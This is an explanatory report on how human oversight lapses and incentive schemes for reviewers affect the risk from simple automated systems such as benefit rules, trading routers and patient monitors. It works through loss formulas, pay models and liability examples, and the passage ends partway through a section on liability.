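# How oversight lapses and monitoring affect the risk from low-capability automated systems

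## How a simple system can do large harm

A low-capability automated system is a program or device that does one narrow task by fixed rules or simple prediction, and does not plan or adapt to the people who oversee it. Welfare agencies use such systems to check claims, brokers use them to send orders to stock exchanges, and hospitals use them to raise alarms. People usually remain responsible for the results, and part of their job is monitoring, which means watching a system's outputs or effects to find errors and stop or correct them. An oversight lapse occurs when they fail to look, notice or act, or when they lack the power to act. The harm from a faulty system therefore depends on both the fault and the monitoring, and the two are easy to confuse afterwards.

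Low-capability automated systems can be as simple as the following three. A benefit rule compares the income a claimant declared with the income on file at the tax office, and issues a debt notice when the two differ by more than a set amount. An order-routing program splits a customer's order to buy or sell shares into smaller orders and sends them to trading venues. A patient monitor measures heart rate through electrodes on the chest and sounds an alarm when the rate crosses a preset limit.

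The legal definition of "AI" draws a different line. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, exclude very simple predictors, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and software that only follows human-written rules. Under the guidelines, a spam filter trained on labelled e-mails counts as AI, but it is still a low-capability system in the sense used here because it only sorts mail. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, covers both systems that decide by predefined rules and those that use machine learning.

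### Why narrow ability does not limit the damage

A faulty rule in an automated system can harm more people than a careless clerk, because the system applies it to every file in the database, while a clerk handles only some of them. The rule repeats the same mistake wherever the same feature appears, which also makes the mistake harder to notice. Clerks err in different ways, so a colleague may spot an unusual error, but a thousand identical wrong notices look consistent with one another.

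Speed adds to the harm a simple system can do. In August 2012 the order router of the US broker Knight Capital, a program whose only task was to pass orders along, began to send out millions of unintended orders while processing 212 small customer orders. This went on for about 45 minutes and Knight lost more than 460 million dollars, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order in the case. The average loss was about 10 million dollars a minute. Without suitable controls, the SEC wrote, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

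The harm a simple system can do also depends on its authority to act. A patient monitor cannot treat anyone, so it does harm only through the staff, by staying silent or by sounding so often that they stop responding. An order router acts directly, because its output is a live order as soon as it is sent. Systems that only recommend fall between these two, and their authority can grow without any change to the software. The EDPS argues that when a reviewer accepts a recommendation mainly because a computer produced it, the process has in effect become automated.

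### The loss formula

A simple formula separates the part of the risk that comes from the system from the part that comes from the watching:

expected loss = decisions × p × (1 − q) × loss per missed error

Here p is the error rate, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, and q is the catch rate, the share of those errors that reviewers find and correct. The system's ability is reflected only in p. The organisation chooses how many decisions to hand over and how much harm a mistake in them can do.

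A hypothetical benefit system makes 2,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 2%, so it produces 40 wrong decisions a day. Each uncorrected error costs 150 dollars. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 8 get through and the loss is 1,200 dollars a day. If reviewers catch 20%, 32 get through and the same system loses 4,800 dollars a day. To bring the loss back down to 1,200 dollars with the weaker reviewers, engineers would have to cut the error rate to 0.5%.

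Besides its everyday errors, the system can develop sudden faults, for example after a bad software update or a change in the format of incoming data. The harm then depends on detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and the moment someone stops it. Suppose a fault spoils 30% of the day's decisions and reviewers catch none of them. The agency then makes 600 wrong decisions and loses 90,000 dollars a day. It loses 630,000 dollars if someone stops the fault after a week, and 8.1 million if nobody notices for 90 days. Over the same 90 days, the everyday errors would cost 432,000 dollars even at the poor catch rate of 20%, about a nineteenth as much.

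Finding a fault of this sort takes different work from finding scattered errors. A reviewer who reads one file at a time may see several bad decisions and take each for a one-off, but a count of notices sent or appeals won would jump within days. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight in high-risk settings, makes a similar distinction between real-time oversight of single outputs and "systemic" oversight, which often uses data pooled over days or weeks. How quickly either kind must work depends on the pace of the system, and a benefit agency that found a fault in 45 minutes would be very fast.

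The formula treats every missed error as equally harmful and assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct decision, although Gaube and colleagues point to studies in which human oversight introduced errors and biases. It also treats p and q as independent, which they probably are not. The EDPS warns that organisations that rely on human checks may put off testing and repairing the system, which would raise p. Still, the formula is a fair guide to where oversight should go. In its checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) calls for oversight in proportion to the risk a system poses to individuals and society, and the sophistication of the software is a poor measure of that risk.

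### Four kinds of lapse

To catch an error, someone has to look at the wrong output, notice the error, try to do something about it, and have the power to succeed. The catch rate, q, is the product of the success rates at these four steps, with each rate counting only the errors handled successfully at the previous step. If each step works 90% of the time, the catch rate is about 66%, which in the example above means a loss of roughly 2,060 dollars a day even though each person is doing fairly well. If any step fails completely, q is zero however good the others are. An invented case of each lapse may help to distinguish them.

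- **Not looking.** A supervisor at a benefit agency has to read 50 debt notices a week before they go out. In the busy season she signs the sheet and leaves the notices unopened.
- **Not noticing.** A hospital technician scans a wall of 24 heart traces every few minutes. One trace froze an hour ago, and he passes over it because it resembles a steady one.
- **Not acting.** A trader sees orders in one stock leaving at ten times the usual rate. He assumes that a large client is behind them and that someone upstairs knows, and he goes back to his own work.
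- **No power to act.** A call-centre worker hears from a dozen claimants about the same wrong deduction and can see exactly what has happened. Her software gives her no way to halt the deductions, and the technical team takes six weeks to answer a request.

These distinctions matter because a remedy for one lapse may do nothing for another. A clearer display might have helped the technician, but it would not help the call-centre worker, who already knows what is wrong. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between monitoring and intervention. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and overseers detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene successfully, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment.

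People with formal authority to override an automated system cannot always use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. The formal procedure put advisers in charge and let them override the algorithm. But they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in, and in some places, the EDPS reports, local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

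### Why people watch machines badly

Psychologists who study work with machines have names for several ways in which attention to a system fails.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the experimental work to Norman Mackworth, who reported in 1948 that people watching for occasional signals missed more of them over time, with a clear decline after the first half hour. Researchers still dispute what changes. The watcher may become worse at telling a signal from the background, demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop attending to the display. Klein and Feltmate point out that the third explanation is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two.

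Automation complacency means checking a system less than its error rate and stakes warrant because it usually works. Automation bias means following a system's advice despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The two overlap, and in their review of both literatures, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and simple practice does not remove it. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, so a more senior reviewer will not necessarily prevent them.

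Alert fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many earlier ones needed no action. The term comes mostly from hospitals and is used loosely. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many did not formally define it. False alarms, which sound when nothing is wrong, teach staff to distrust the device, but Michels and colleagues note that too many true alarms can also cause alert fatigue. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes "conditioned inattention" as the most dangerous form, in which staff who have heard thousands of harmless alarms assume the next one is harmless too, without assessing it.

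These terms all describe the person at the screen. They don't cover the call-centre worker who is attentive but has no way to halt the deductions, and an inquiry that looks only for inattentive staff will miss her case.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial process control and flight decks, is the classic account of why monitoring an automated system is so hard. Bainbridge described a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the duty of monitoring the rest. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. The operator is unlikely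 to notice, because people are poor at monitoring a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because, as Bainbridge remarked, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her deeper objection is that the organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. If the machine decides faster and weighs more factors than anyone can follow, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Taking over is no easier, because manual skill fades without use and the operator needs it when something unusual has gone wrong. Some controllers also mask a developing fault by continually correcting for it, which keeps the readings steady until the fault is beyond control.

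Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to expect q in the formula to fall when p falls. Suppose engineers halve the error rate of the benefit system to 1%, and reviewers, who now meet half as many errors, relax until they catch only 50% of them. Ten errors a day get through instead of eight, and the loss rises from 1,200 to 1,500 dollars, even though the system is more accurate. The lower error rate reduces the loss only if reviewers still catch more than 60% of errors. These figures are invented, and Bainbridge gave no rate at which attention decays. She cited laboratory work for the half-hour limit but none for the claim that people stop watching a system that has long worked.

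Her argument is strongest for the order router, which no one can check in real time. For failures that fast, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment needed. Her argument is weaker for the benefit rule, because a debt notice can wait a day and a clerk with the file and a calculator can work out whether it is right. That work is tedious, and someone has to be given the time to do it. The patient monitor already has the alarm she recommended, but alarms often lead to alert fatigue. She foresaw some of this, warning that too many flashing red lights would confuse operators more than help them.

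Several kinds of evidence can help establish how far catch rates fall in practice and what raises them, but each has limits. An economic model or a calculation shows what follows from its assumptions, such as how low q can go before a better system does more harm, but it cannot supply the true value of q. Experiments can show that a change in the task or the display causes people to catch more or fewer errors, though the sessions are usually short and errors are far more common than at work. Records from systems in use give rates under real conditions, but they contain only the errors that somebody eventually found, and they rarely reveal what would have happened under different oversight. An official report on a failure can trace who saw what, and when, in far more detail than any dataset, but it cannot show how common such failures are, because officials investigate only after something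 has gone badly wrong.

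## Economic models of paying people to check

Bainbridge argued that people stop watching a reliable machine because human attention is limited. Economists expect even a reviewer who never tires to stop checking. If checking takes effort, and the reviewer's pay depends on whether the finished work is right, then the reviewer gains less from checking each time the system improves.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, named this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. They were writing about modern AI tools, but their argument depends on how often a system is wrong and hardly at all on what else it can do, so it also applies to simpler systems such as a benefit rule or a patient monitor. Suppose a clerk reviews debt notices and earns a bonus for every notice that turns out to be correct. If one notice in five is wrong, careful reading often saves a bonus the clerk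 would otherwise lose, but if only one in a thousand is wrong, a clerk who signs everything unread still collects 99.9% of the bonuses. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, which reports a discussion with Cachon, likewise says that workers put in less effort because they expect that a careful review will probably find nothing.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online magazine, Bastani and Cachon found that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as a system becomes more reliable. So even when a good system with an attentive reviewer would give the best result, a rational employer may put off adopting the system, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

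In a model by the economist Susan Athey, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, a better AI can leave a firm worse off if people respond by putting in less effort. The firm may do better to let a person decide, even one whose judgement is worse than the AI's, because people have a reason to pay attention when the decision is theirs.

### How fast the pay has to rise

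*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) presents a simple model of the pay problem. The reviewer of a system with error rate p chooses an effort level e, from 0 (accept the output unread) to 1 (check it fully), and the employer cannot observe the choice. The catch rate q(e) now depends on effort, which costs the reviewer c(e). The finished output is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

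In the easiest version, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. Half effort then catches half of the errors, and each further bit of care costs more than the last. If the employer pays R for each correct output, the reviewer's expected gain per item is

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate Rp and the cost at the rate e, so the reviewer increases effort until e = Rp, or to full effort if Rp is above 1. To hold effort at 0.5, the employer has to set R = 5 when the system is wrong 10% of the time and R = 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. A full check costs the reviewer 0.5 in these units, so if it takes five dollars' worth of a clerk's time, the two rewards are $50 and $500 per correct notice.

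Nearly all of that money pays the reviewer for the system's work. At p = 1% and R = 50, a reviewer who does nothing expects to earn 49.50 per item, and one who works at half effort expects 49.75. The employer spends almost 50 per item to create a difference of 0.25, which is just enough to induce effort that costs the reviewer 0.125.

Yin and colleagues prove two more general results. First, if pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and the reviewer is risk-neutral, expected pay per item must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on the least effort the employer will accept. Second, they allow much more complicated rules, such as bonuses for reaching an accuracy target or for agreeing with other reviewers. They conclude that under any rule that depends only on whether finished outputs are correct, the required pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero. This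 lower bound grows much more slowly than C/p, with the logarithm of 1/p for a risk-neutral reviewer.

Random spot checks do not solve the problem, because a random sample contains errors at the same low rate as the rest of the output, so an idle reviewer passes almost every check. Suppose the employer verifies 5% of items and pays only for the correct ones. The gain from extra effort is now 0.05 × R × p, so at p = 1% the reward has to be 1,000 per verified item to hold effort at 0.5. Sampling saves the employer the work of verifying everything, but average pay is still 49.75 per item.

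### Fines, batches and bounties

Yin and colleagues' results depend heavily on their assumption that no payment can fall below zero. They do not work out what happens without it, but this can be done with the easy version of their model. If the employer pays a flat 0.375 per item and fines the reviewer F for each output that turns out wrong, the reviewer's effort is e = Fp. Half effort then requires a fine of 5 at p = 10% and 50 at p = 1%, the same values as R. The reviewer rarely pays the fine, though, and at half effort the expected fine is 0.25 per item at either error rate. That leaves average pay of 0.125, just enough to cover the effort.

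With fines, the average cost of oversight stays flat as the system improves, but the size of the fine rises sharply. At p = 1%, the fine for one missed error equals the reviewer's wages for 133 items. Few clerks could pay that, and anyone who dislikes risk would want a much higher wage before accepting the job. The assumption of non-negative pay is therefore reasonable for most employees. But it depends on the employment contract, and the paradox is weaker where a reviewer has a lot to lose, as a partner in an audit firm might.

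An employer can get some of the effect of a fine by withholding pay for a whole batch if any item is wrong. At p = 1%, suppose the reviewer earns about 82 if all 100 items in a batch are correct and nothing otherwise. Half effort is then the reviewer's best choice, and the average cost is about 0.50 per item instead of 49.75, although no payment is negative. This is a counterexample to the general theorem if the employer is free to redesign the scheme. The proof considers a single payment rule that must sustain effort at every possible error rate, whereas here the employer chooses the batch size and bonus to suit p. The practical drawbacks are that the employer must find out the truth about every item, and that a reviewer who works exactly as hard as the employer wants goes unpaid for about 39% of batches.

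A bounty for each real error corrected also keeps the average cost down. Effort equals the bounty times p, so the bounty has to be 5 in the first case and 50 in the second, but average pay is 0.25 in both because the employer no longer rewards outputs that were already right. The theorem does not cover bounties, since they depend on the system's original output as well as the final one. But at p = 1%, a reviewer at half effort would earn about one bounty per 200 items, and some reviewers would be tempted to "correct" outputs that were already right. The employer also has to know p and raise the bounty each time the system improves.

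### When a better system lets more errors through

An employer may well leave pay alone while engineers improve the system. Yin and colleagues do not calculate what happens to risk in that case, but it follows directly from e = Rp. The share of all outputs that are wrong and stay wrong is

missed errors = p(1 − Rp)

as long as Rp is no more than 1. This share is largest at p = 1/(2R), where reviewers catch half of the errors. With R = 5, the worst error rate is 10%:

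| Error rate (p) | Catch rate | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Missed errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 200 | 0 |
| 15% | 75% | 150 | 37.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 5% | 25% | 50 | 37.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 10 | 9.5 |

A system that is wrong one time in ten lets through more errors than one that is wrong one time in five, because reviewers have more reason to check the worse system. A system that is wrong one time in a hundred is much safer than the one-in-ten system, even though its reviewers check almost nothing.

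For the benefit system described earlier, with 2,000 decisions a day and a 2% error rate, a catch rate of 80% requires R = 40 in this model. If engineers halve the error rate to 1% and pay stays the same, the catch rate falls to 40%. Twelve errors a day then get through instead of 8, and the daily loss rises from 1,200 to 1,800 dollars. The loss drops below its original level only when the error rate is below 0.5%.

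Some of these results depend on the assumption that full effort catches every error. If it catches only 80%, the error rate at which reviewers miss the most errors, with R = 5, moves to about 16%. The one-in-five system then becomes slightly worse than the one-in-ten system, with 72 missed errors per 1,000 compared with 68. There is still good reason to expect a dangerous middle range, but the model is probably not a reliable guide to exactly where it lies. The calculation also assumes that reviewers know p and respond only to money.

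If a sensible employer adjusts the pay, the jump in risk can become more abrupt. Suppose again that a full check costs the reviewer 5 dollars and each missed error costs the employer 10,000 dollars. When the system is wrong 5% of the time, full attention costs the employer 200 dollars per item in accuracy pay and prevents an expected loss of 500 dollars, so the employer pays for it and no errors get through. At 3%, full attention costs 333 dollars and prevents an expected loss of only 300. Paying for partial attention is no better, so the employer stops paying for attention and every error gets through, even though a check that costs the reviewer 5 dollars would have prevented that 300-dollar loss. If part of the loss falls on claimants and the employer isn't legally liable for it, the employer stops paying at a higher error rate.

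Besides changing pay, an employer can make inspection faster or easier, which Cachon recommends, according to Wharton. In the model, if a better display makes any given level of effort half as burdensome, the employer needs only half the reward to get the same catch rate. If the reward stays the same, the worst-case share of missed errors halves.

Bastani and Cachon also favour systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over uniformly reliable ones. Suppose a system has an overall error rate of 1%, and all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the cases, such as claimants with irregular income. The error rate within that tenth is 10%, so a reward of 5 is enough for half effort there, and nobody needs to check the rest. Average pay over all cases drops from 49.75 to 0.475 for the same number of missed errors. Simple systems may have an advantage here, because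 the people who wrote a fixed rule can often say in advance which cases it handles badly.

### Planting known errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for correcting sentinel items, which are errors that the employer deliberately plants among the ordinary work and whose correct answers it has on file. Each item has a small probability, called the planting rate, of being a sentinel. Data-labelling companies have long mixed in test items with known answers, but when the system gets such an item right, a reviewer can pass by accepting its answer without checking. Reviewers have to check a sentinel item to pass it, because the output they see is always wrong.

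In the easy version of the model, the reviewer's effort is

e = planting rate × bonus

and the system's own error rate has dropped out. With 5% of items planted and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5. Reviewers then catch half of the real errors whether the system is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1% of the time, so every improvement in the system reduces the missed errors in proportion. The benefit agency would see 20 missed errors a day at an error rate of 2%, 10 at 1%, and 1 at 0.1%.

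This table compares the schemes when the employer wants to hold effort at 0.5. Only the first and last rows follow the schemes that Yin and colleagues analyse.

| Scheme | Size of each reward or fine at p = 10% | The same at p = 1% | Average pay per item at p = 10% | The same at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for each correct output | 5 | 50 | 4.75 | 49.75 |
| Wage of 0.375, with a fine for each wrong output | 5 | 50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
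| Bounty for each real error corrected | 5 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bonus for each planted error corrected (5% planted) | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A bounty costs the same on average as a sentinel bonus, but with planted items the bonus stays modest, comes often enough to feel real, and needs no adjustment when the system improves. However, the employer also has to prepare the items and pay for the time reviewers spend on them. The benefit agency would need to plant about 105 false notices a day. Reviewers working at half effort would miss half of them, so the agency would also need a reliable way to stop the missed notices before they reached claimants.

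The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise planted items before checking them, because they would then check only those and approve the rest unchecked. Partial recognition does less damage. Effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is to be planted, so if that estimate falls from 5% to 4%, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Yin and colleagues suggest planting the system's own past mistakes, which look exactly like real errors because they were real errors. For a benefit rule, notices that claimants had overturned on appeal would be an obvious source. However, a reviewer who learns to look for past mistakes may still miss a new kind of fault. The alternative is to alter correct outputs, which is easier to do in quantity but can produce unnatural errors.

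The evidence that sentinel pay works is so far mostly mathematical. Yin and colleagues tested their method on an opinion survey and a set of protein data, aiming to estimate a quantity precisely on a fixed budget. It matched the precision of the alternatives for roughly 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the proteins. However, the reviewers were simulated and followed the model's own formula for effort. The method still did better when the simulated reviewers partly recognised the planted items, or cared less about money than the employer supposed, so it tolerates some mistakes in its assumptions. Only trials in real workplaces can show whether people respond to planted errors as the model assumes.

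### Reviewers who overrate the system

The reviewers in these pay models know the true error rate, but Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who does not. The worker has a fixed amount of time and wants to complete as many cases correctly as possible, so must choose between checking each case well and getting through more cases. Each case takes a set-up time t₀ and a review time t. If the system's output is wrong, the review corrects it with probability 1 − e^(−t), where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

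As the system improves, a worker who judges it accurately spends less time on each case, finishes more cases, and gets more of them right, but a worker who overrates it cuts review time too far. Qi and Wang prove that if the overestimate is large enough, improving the system lowers total output over some range, and that the worker can get fewer cases right than without the system.

Their formulas allow a worked example. A clerk has a 480-minute day, and each case takes nine minutes to set up. One minute of review catches 63% of errors, and two minutes catch 86%. The system is wrong 31.6% of the time, but the clerk believes it is wrong only 10% of the time. (In Qi and Wang's terms, the clerk overestimates by a factor of two how well the system's scale translates into performance.)

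| Situation | Review time per case | Correct cases per day | Wrong cases per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system contributes nothing | 2.5 minutes | 38 | 3 |
| The clerk judges the system accurately | 1.3 minutes | 43 | 4 |
| The clerk overrates the system | None | 36 | 17 |

Given what the clerk believes, skipping the review is the right choice, because the time is better spent on new cases. The clerk completes only about two fewer correct cases a day than with no system, but the number of wrong cases rises fivefold. Qi and Wang count a failed case as worth zero, so their performance measure leaves most of this out. If a wrong case does harm, as a false debt notice does, overrating the system is considerably worse than their results suggest.

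Underrating the system is less dangerous. The worker spends too long on each case and finishes fewer, but output still rises as the system improves, just more slowly. Qi and Wang also find that mild scepticism among workers can increase a firm's profit, because sceptical workers take more care over each case. The firm wants more care than workers would otherwise take, since it pays to run the system on every case and they do not. In Qi and Wang's calculations, the firm always gains from correcting a worker's overestimate of the system but can lose from correcting a mild underestimate.

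They suggest training, performance tests on relevant tasks and open reporting of failure rates. They doubt that experience alone will correct people's beliefs, partly because AI models change quickly and people use them for very different tasks. That reason is weaker for a fixed rule that does one job, since the organisation can check a sample thoroughly and tell reviewers the result. Another of their reasons, which applies to any system, is that people often learn whether a recommendation was right only when they followed it, so their experience is a biased sample.

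### Keeping the skill to check

Pay and beliefs affect how hard a reviewer tries, but the reviewer's ability to find errors can also fade over months and years, as Bainbridge warned about manual skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) treats this as an investment problem. A firm decides how much work to route through a person who is currently worse at it than the system. Giving the person more work lowers output now but maintains the skill the firm needs when the system fails.

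Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, builds on their work and derives a formula for the share of work that must pass through people if their skill is not to decline. Skill grows at a rate φ when a person works on a case in which the system has failed, and erodes at a rate γ when the person is not involved. If h is the share of cases a person works on, skill holds steady when the gains, φph, match the losses, γ(1 − h). The minimum share is therefore

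h = γ / (φp + γ)

As the failure rate p falls, this share rises towards 100%. In the model, learning happens only when the system fails, so a more reliable system provides fewer chances to learn while forgetting continues at the same pace. Bauer's values for radiology are p = 0.10, φ = 0.40 and γ = 0.45, which give a minimum of 92%. For software development, where he puts the failure rate at 30%, the minimum is 75%. If the radiology system failed only 1% of the time and nothing else changed, the minimum would be 99%.

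These percentages are illustrative. Bauer says he set the parameters by sign and order of magnitude and did not estimate them. One of his guides to the erosion rate is a study of experienced endoscopists. Their unassisted detection rate for growths called adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had worked with AI. Other researchers dispute whether the AI caused the fall.

The formula is more sensitive to the assumption that people learn only from failures. Bauer tests this by supposing that people learn some fraction as much from checking a correct output as from a failure. If the fraction is one half, the radiology minimum drops from 92% to 67%. If people learn equally from both, the error rate no longer matters and the minimum is 53%. Bauer thinks the true fraction is low, and cites an experiment in which inexperienced mammogram readers did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong.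 But that experiment measured how far a bad suggestion misleads people, not how much they learn from checking a good one. The fraction probably varies with the task. A clerk who recalculates a debt from the original file practises the whole skill even when the notice is right, while a technician who glances at a steady heart trace practises very little.

The formula also gives only the amount of practice that keeps skill constant, and a firm may reasonably decide that keeping it constant is not worthwhile. In the model of Singh and colleagues, greater reliability changes the opportunities to learn the skill and makes it less likely that anyone will need it. The level of human involvement that is best for the firm can therefore be highest at intermediate reliability. They list several ways to provide practice, including work settings without AI, a minimum number of cases that a person must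 handle before getting access to it, and a rule that people record their own judgement before they see the system's. Each of these reduces output today, and part of the return may go to a competitor because workers take their skill with them when they change jobs.

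## Economic models of liability and unchecked output

In the pay models, the employer usually bears the whole cost of a missed error and has to get a reviewer to look for it. In practice, the employer often bears only part of that cost. If an agency sends a wrong debt notice, the claimant loses money, and the agency loses something only if the claimant appeals and wins. Economists of liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, study how the division of the loss affects the amount of checking.

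### When it pays to leave output unchecked

A firm that considers only its own costs will check an output if

cost of a check < p × q × loss per missed error × the firm's share of that loss

This inequality is a simple version of an argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026). They argue that when automation is cheap and verification is expensive, a firm can rationally use a system without verifying its output, because the firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. They discuss AI agents far more capable than a benefit rule, but the inequality applies to any system with a known error rate.

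Suppose a private contractor runs the benefit system described earlier, which makes 2,000 decisions a day with a 2% error rate. Each missed error causes a loss of 150 dollars, of which the contractor bears a quarter and claimants bear the rest. A check costs 1 dollar per decision and catches 80% of errors.

| Dollars per day | Cost of checks | Contractor's losses | Claimants' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
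| Contractor checks every decision | 2,000 | 300 | 900 | 3,200 |
| Contractor checks nothing | 0 | 1,500 | 4,500 | 6,000 |

The contractor saves 800 dollars a day by not checking, while claimants lose an extra 3,600 dollars. The contractor would save money by checking only if it bore at least 42% of each loss. Public agencies that pass the cost of errors on to claimants have the same incentive not to check, even though they don't seek a profit.

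Checks are worth their cost to the contractor and claimants together when the error rate is above 0.83%, but to the contractor alone only when it is above 3.3%. So at an error rate of 4%, the contractor checks everything and 16 errors a day get through. If engineers cut the rate to 3%, the contractor stops checking and 60 errors a day get through.

Firms sometimes leave a system unchecked even when they would bear the loss themselves. Knight Capital lost its own money when its order router ran out of control, so it already had a strong financial reason to prevent the fault.

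### More autonomy, less attention

The fading attention that Bainbridge described has a central place in the liability model of Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*. Their main example is a partly self-driving car. Autonomy is the share of situations the system handles by itself, and the user has to intervene in the rest. As autonomy rises, the user pays less attention and responds less well when an intervention is needed:

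expected harm = (1 − autonomy) × harm per intervention at that level of attention

An inattentive user's action falls between what the situation requires and a default that suits the average situation. In one version of the model, harm grows with the square of the gap between the user's action and the right one, so a fall in attention from 80% to 60% doubles the gap and quadruples the harm per intervention.

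Obidzinski and Oytana illustrate the effect with invented numbers. Each intervention also costs the user 40 in effort.

| System | Chance of intervention | Harm per intervention | Expected harm | Expected effort | Development cost | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Low autonomy | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 24 | 5 | 41 |
| High autonomy | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 8 | 25 | 39 |

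The low-autonomy system does the most harm. It doubles the harm per intervention but removes only two fifths of the interventions. Total social cost still falls at each step, because the effort saved outweighs the added harm and the cost of development. A regulator who looked only at total cost would approve the low-autonomy system, even if the extra harm fell on pedestrians and the savings went to drivers.

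The rise in harm from 10 to 12 departs from the formal model of Obidzinski and Oytana, who assume that expected harm falls as autonomy rises. They accept that the opposite is likely in some cases, especially where the decision or the information behind it is complex. The example therefore shows that a modest system can be the most harmful, but finding out how often this happens would require data on real users.

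The model also leaves out two kinds of failure that matter for simple systems. In the model, harm occurs only when a person intervenes, so the system never makes a mistake of its own, and it always hands over the cases it cannot handle. The EDPS lists reliable handovers among the common flawed assumptions about automated decisions. It recommends that a welfare system alert a person when, for example, income records conflict with a claimant's declared income. The benefit rule in the opening example instead issues a debt notice in those cases.

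### Whether the maker or the user should pay

Obidzinski and Oytana divide users into two groups. Aware users know they will be inattentive and may cause harm, while unaware users expect to handle every intervention perfectly. In the example, 25% of users are unaware. These unaware users value the system only for the effort it saves, so they will pay 16 for low autonomy and 32 for high autonomy. If the maker is liable, aware users will pay 10 more, because without the system they would have to pay for the harm they cause.

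| Who pays for the harm | What the maker sells | Price | Maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Low autonomy, to everyone | 16 | 11 |
| User | High autonomy, to everyone | 32 | 7 |
| Maker | Low autonomy, to everyone | 16 | −1 |
| Maker | High autonomy, to everyone | 32 | 1 |
| Maker | High autonomy, to aware users only | 42 | 2 |
| Maker | Low autonomy, to aware users only | 26 | 5.5 |

If users pay for the harm, the maker prefers the low-autonomy system, although high autonomy has the lower social cost. Aware users who bear the harm would pay only 14 for low autonomy, which cuts the profit in the first row to 9, but low autonomy is still the maker's best choice. If the maker pays for the harm and sells to everyone, high autonomy becomes more profitable. But the maker can earn still more by raising the price to 42 and selling only to aware users, which leaves a quarter of users without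 the system.

The last row follows from Obidzinski and Oytana's figures, although they do not calculate it, and it weakens the case for maker liability in their example. A liable maker does best by selling the low-autonomy system only to aware users, which results in a total social cost of 44.5, compared with 41 when users pay for the harm. In their general model, a liable maker with many unaware customers may not develop the system at all. Policymakers therefore face a trade-off, since maker liability can encourage investment in a better system but also restrict its use.

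The basic model treats attention as a fixed response to autonomy. In an extension, aware users can choose to pay more attention at some cost to themselves. Their gain from a little more attention is

chance of intervention × user's share of the harm × harm prevented per intervention

This resembles the pay model in which a reviewer's effort equals the reward times the error rate. If interventions become a tenth as common, the incentive to pay attention also falls to a tenth. An employer could raise the reward to compensate, but a user's share of the harm cannot exceed 100% unless courts award more than the damage done. When every user is aware, Obidzinski and Oytana find that users should bear full liability. Full liability does not make unaware users more attentive, because they expect to cause no harm.

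User liability also works only if users can pay. Obidzinski and Oytana cite Hay and Spier (2005), who proposed that the manufacturer should pay for any damage that the user of a product cannot cover. The problem is most serious for sudden faults. The 90-day fault in the benefit system cost 8.1 million dollars, and a contractor with assets of 2 million could pay only about a quarter of that, even if the law made it liable for the full amount.

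### Why liability has to lead to checking

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a professional, the operator, who chooses between a safe action and a risky one that may harm a third party. A system recommends one of the two. Its recommendation is right if the system is reliable on that occasion and no better than a coin toss if it is not. The operator can pay for a check, which exposes only some of the unreliable recommendations. The paper is about generative AI, but the model would apply equally well to a simple classifier that clears or blocks a payment.

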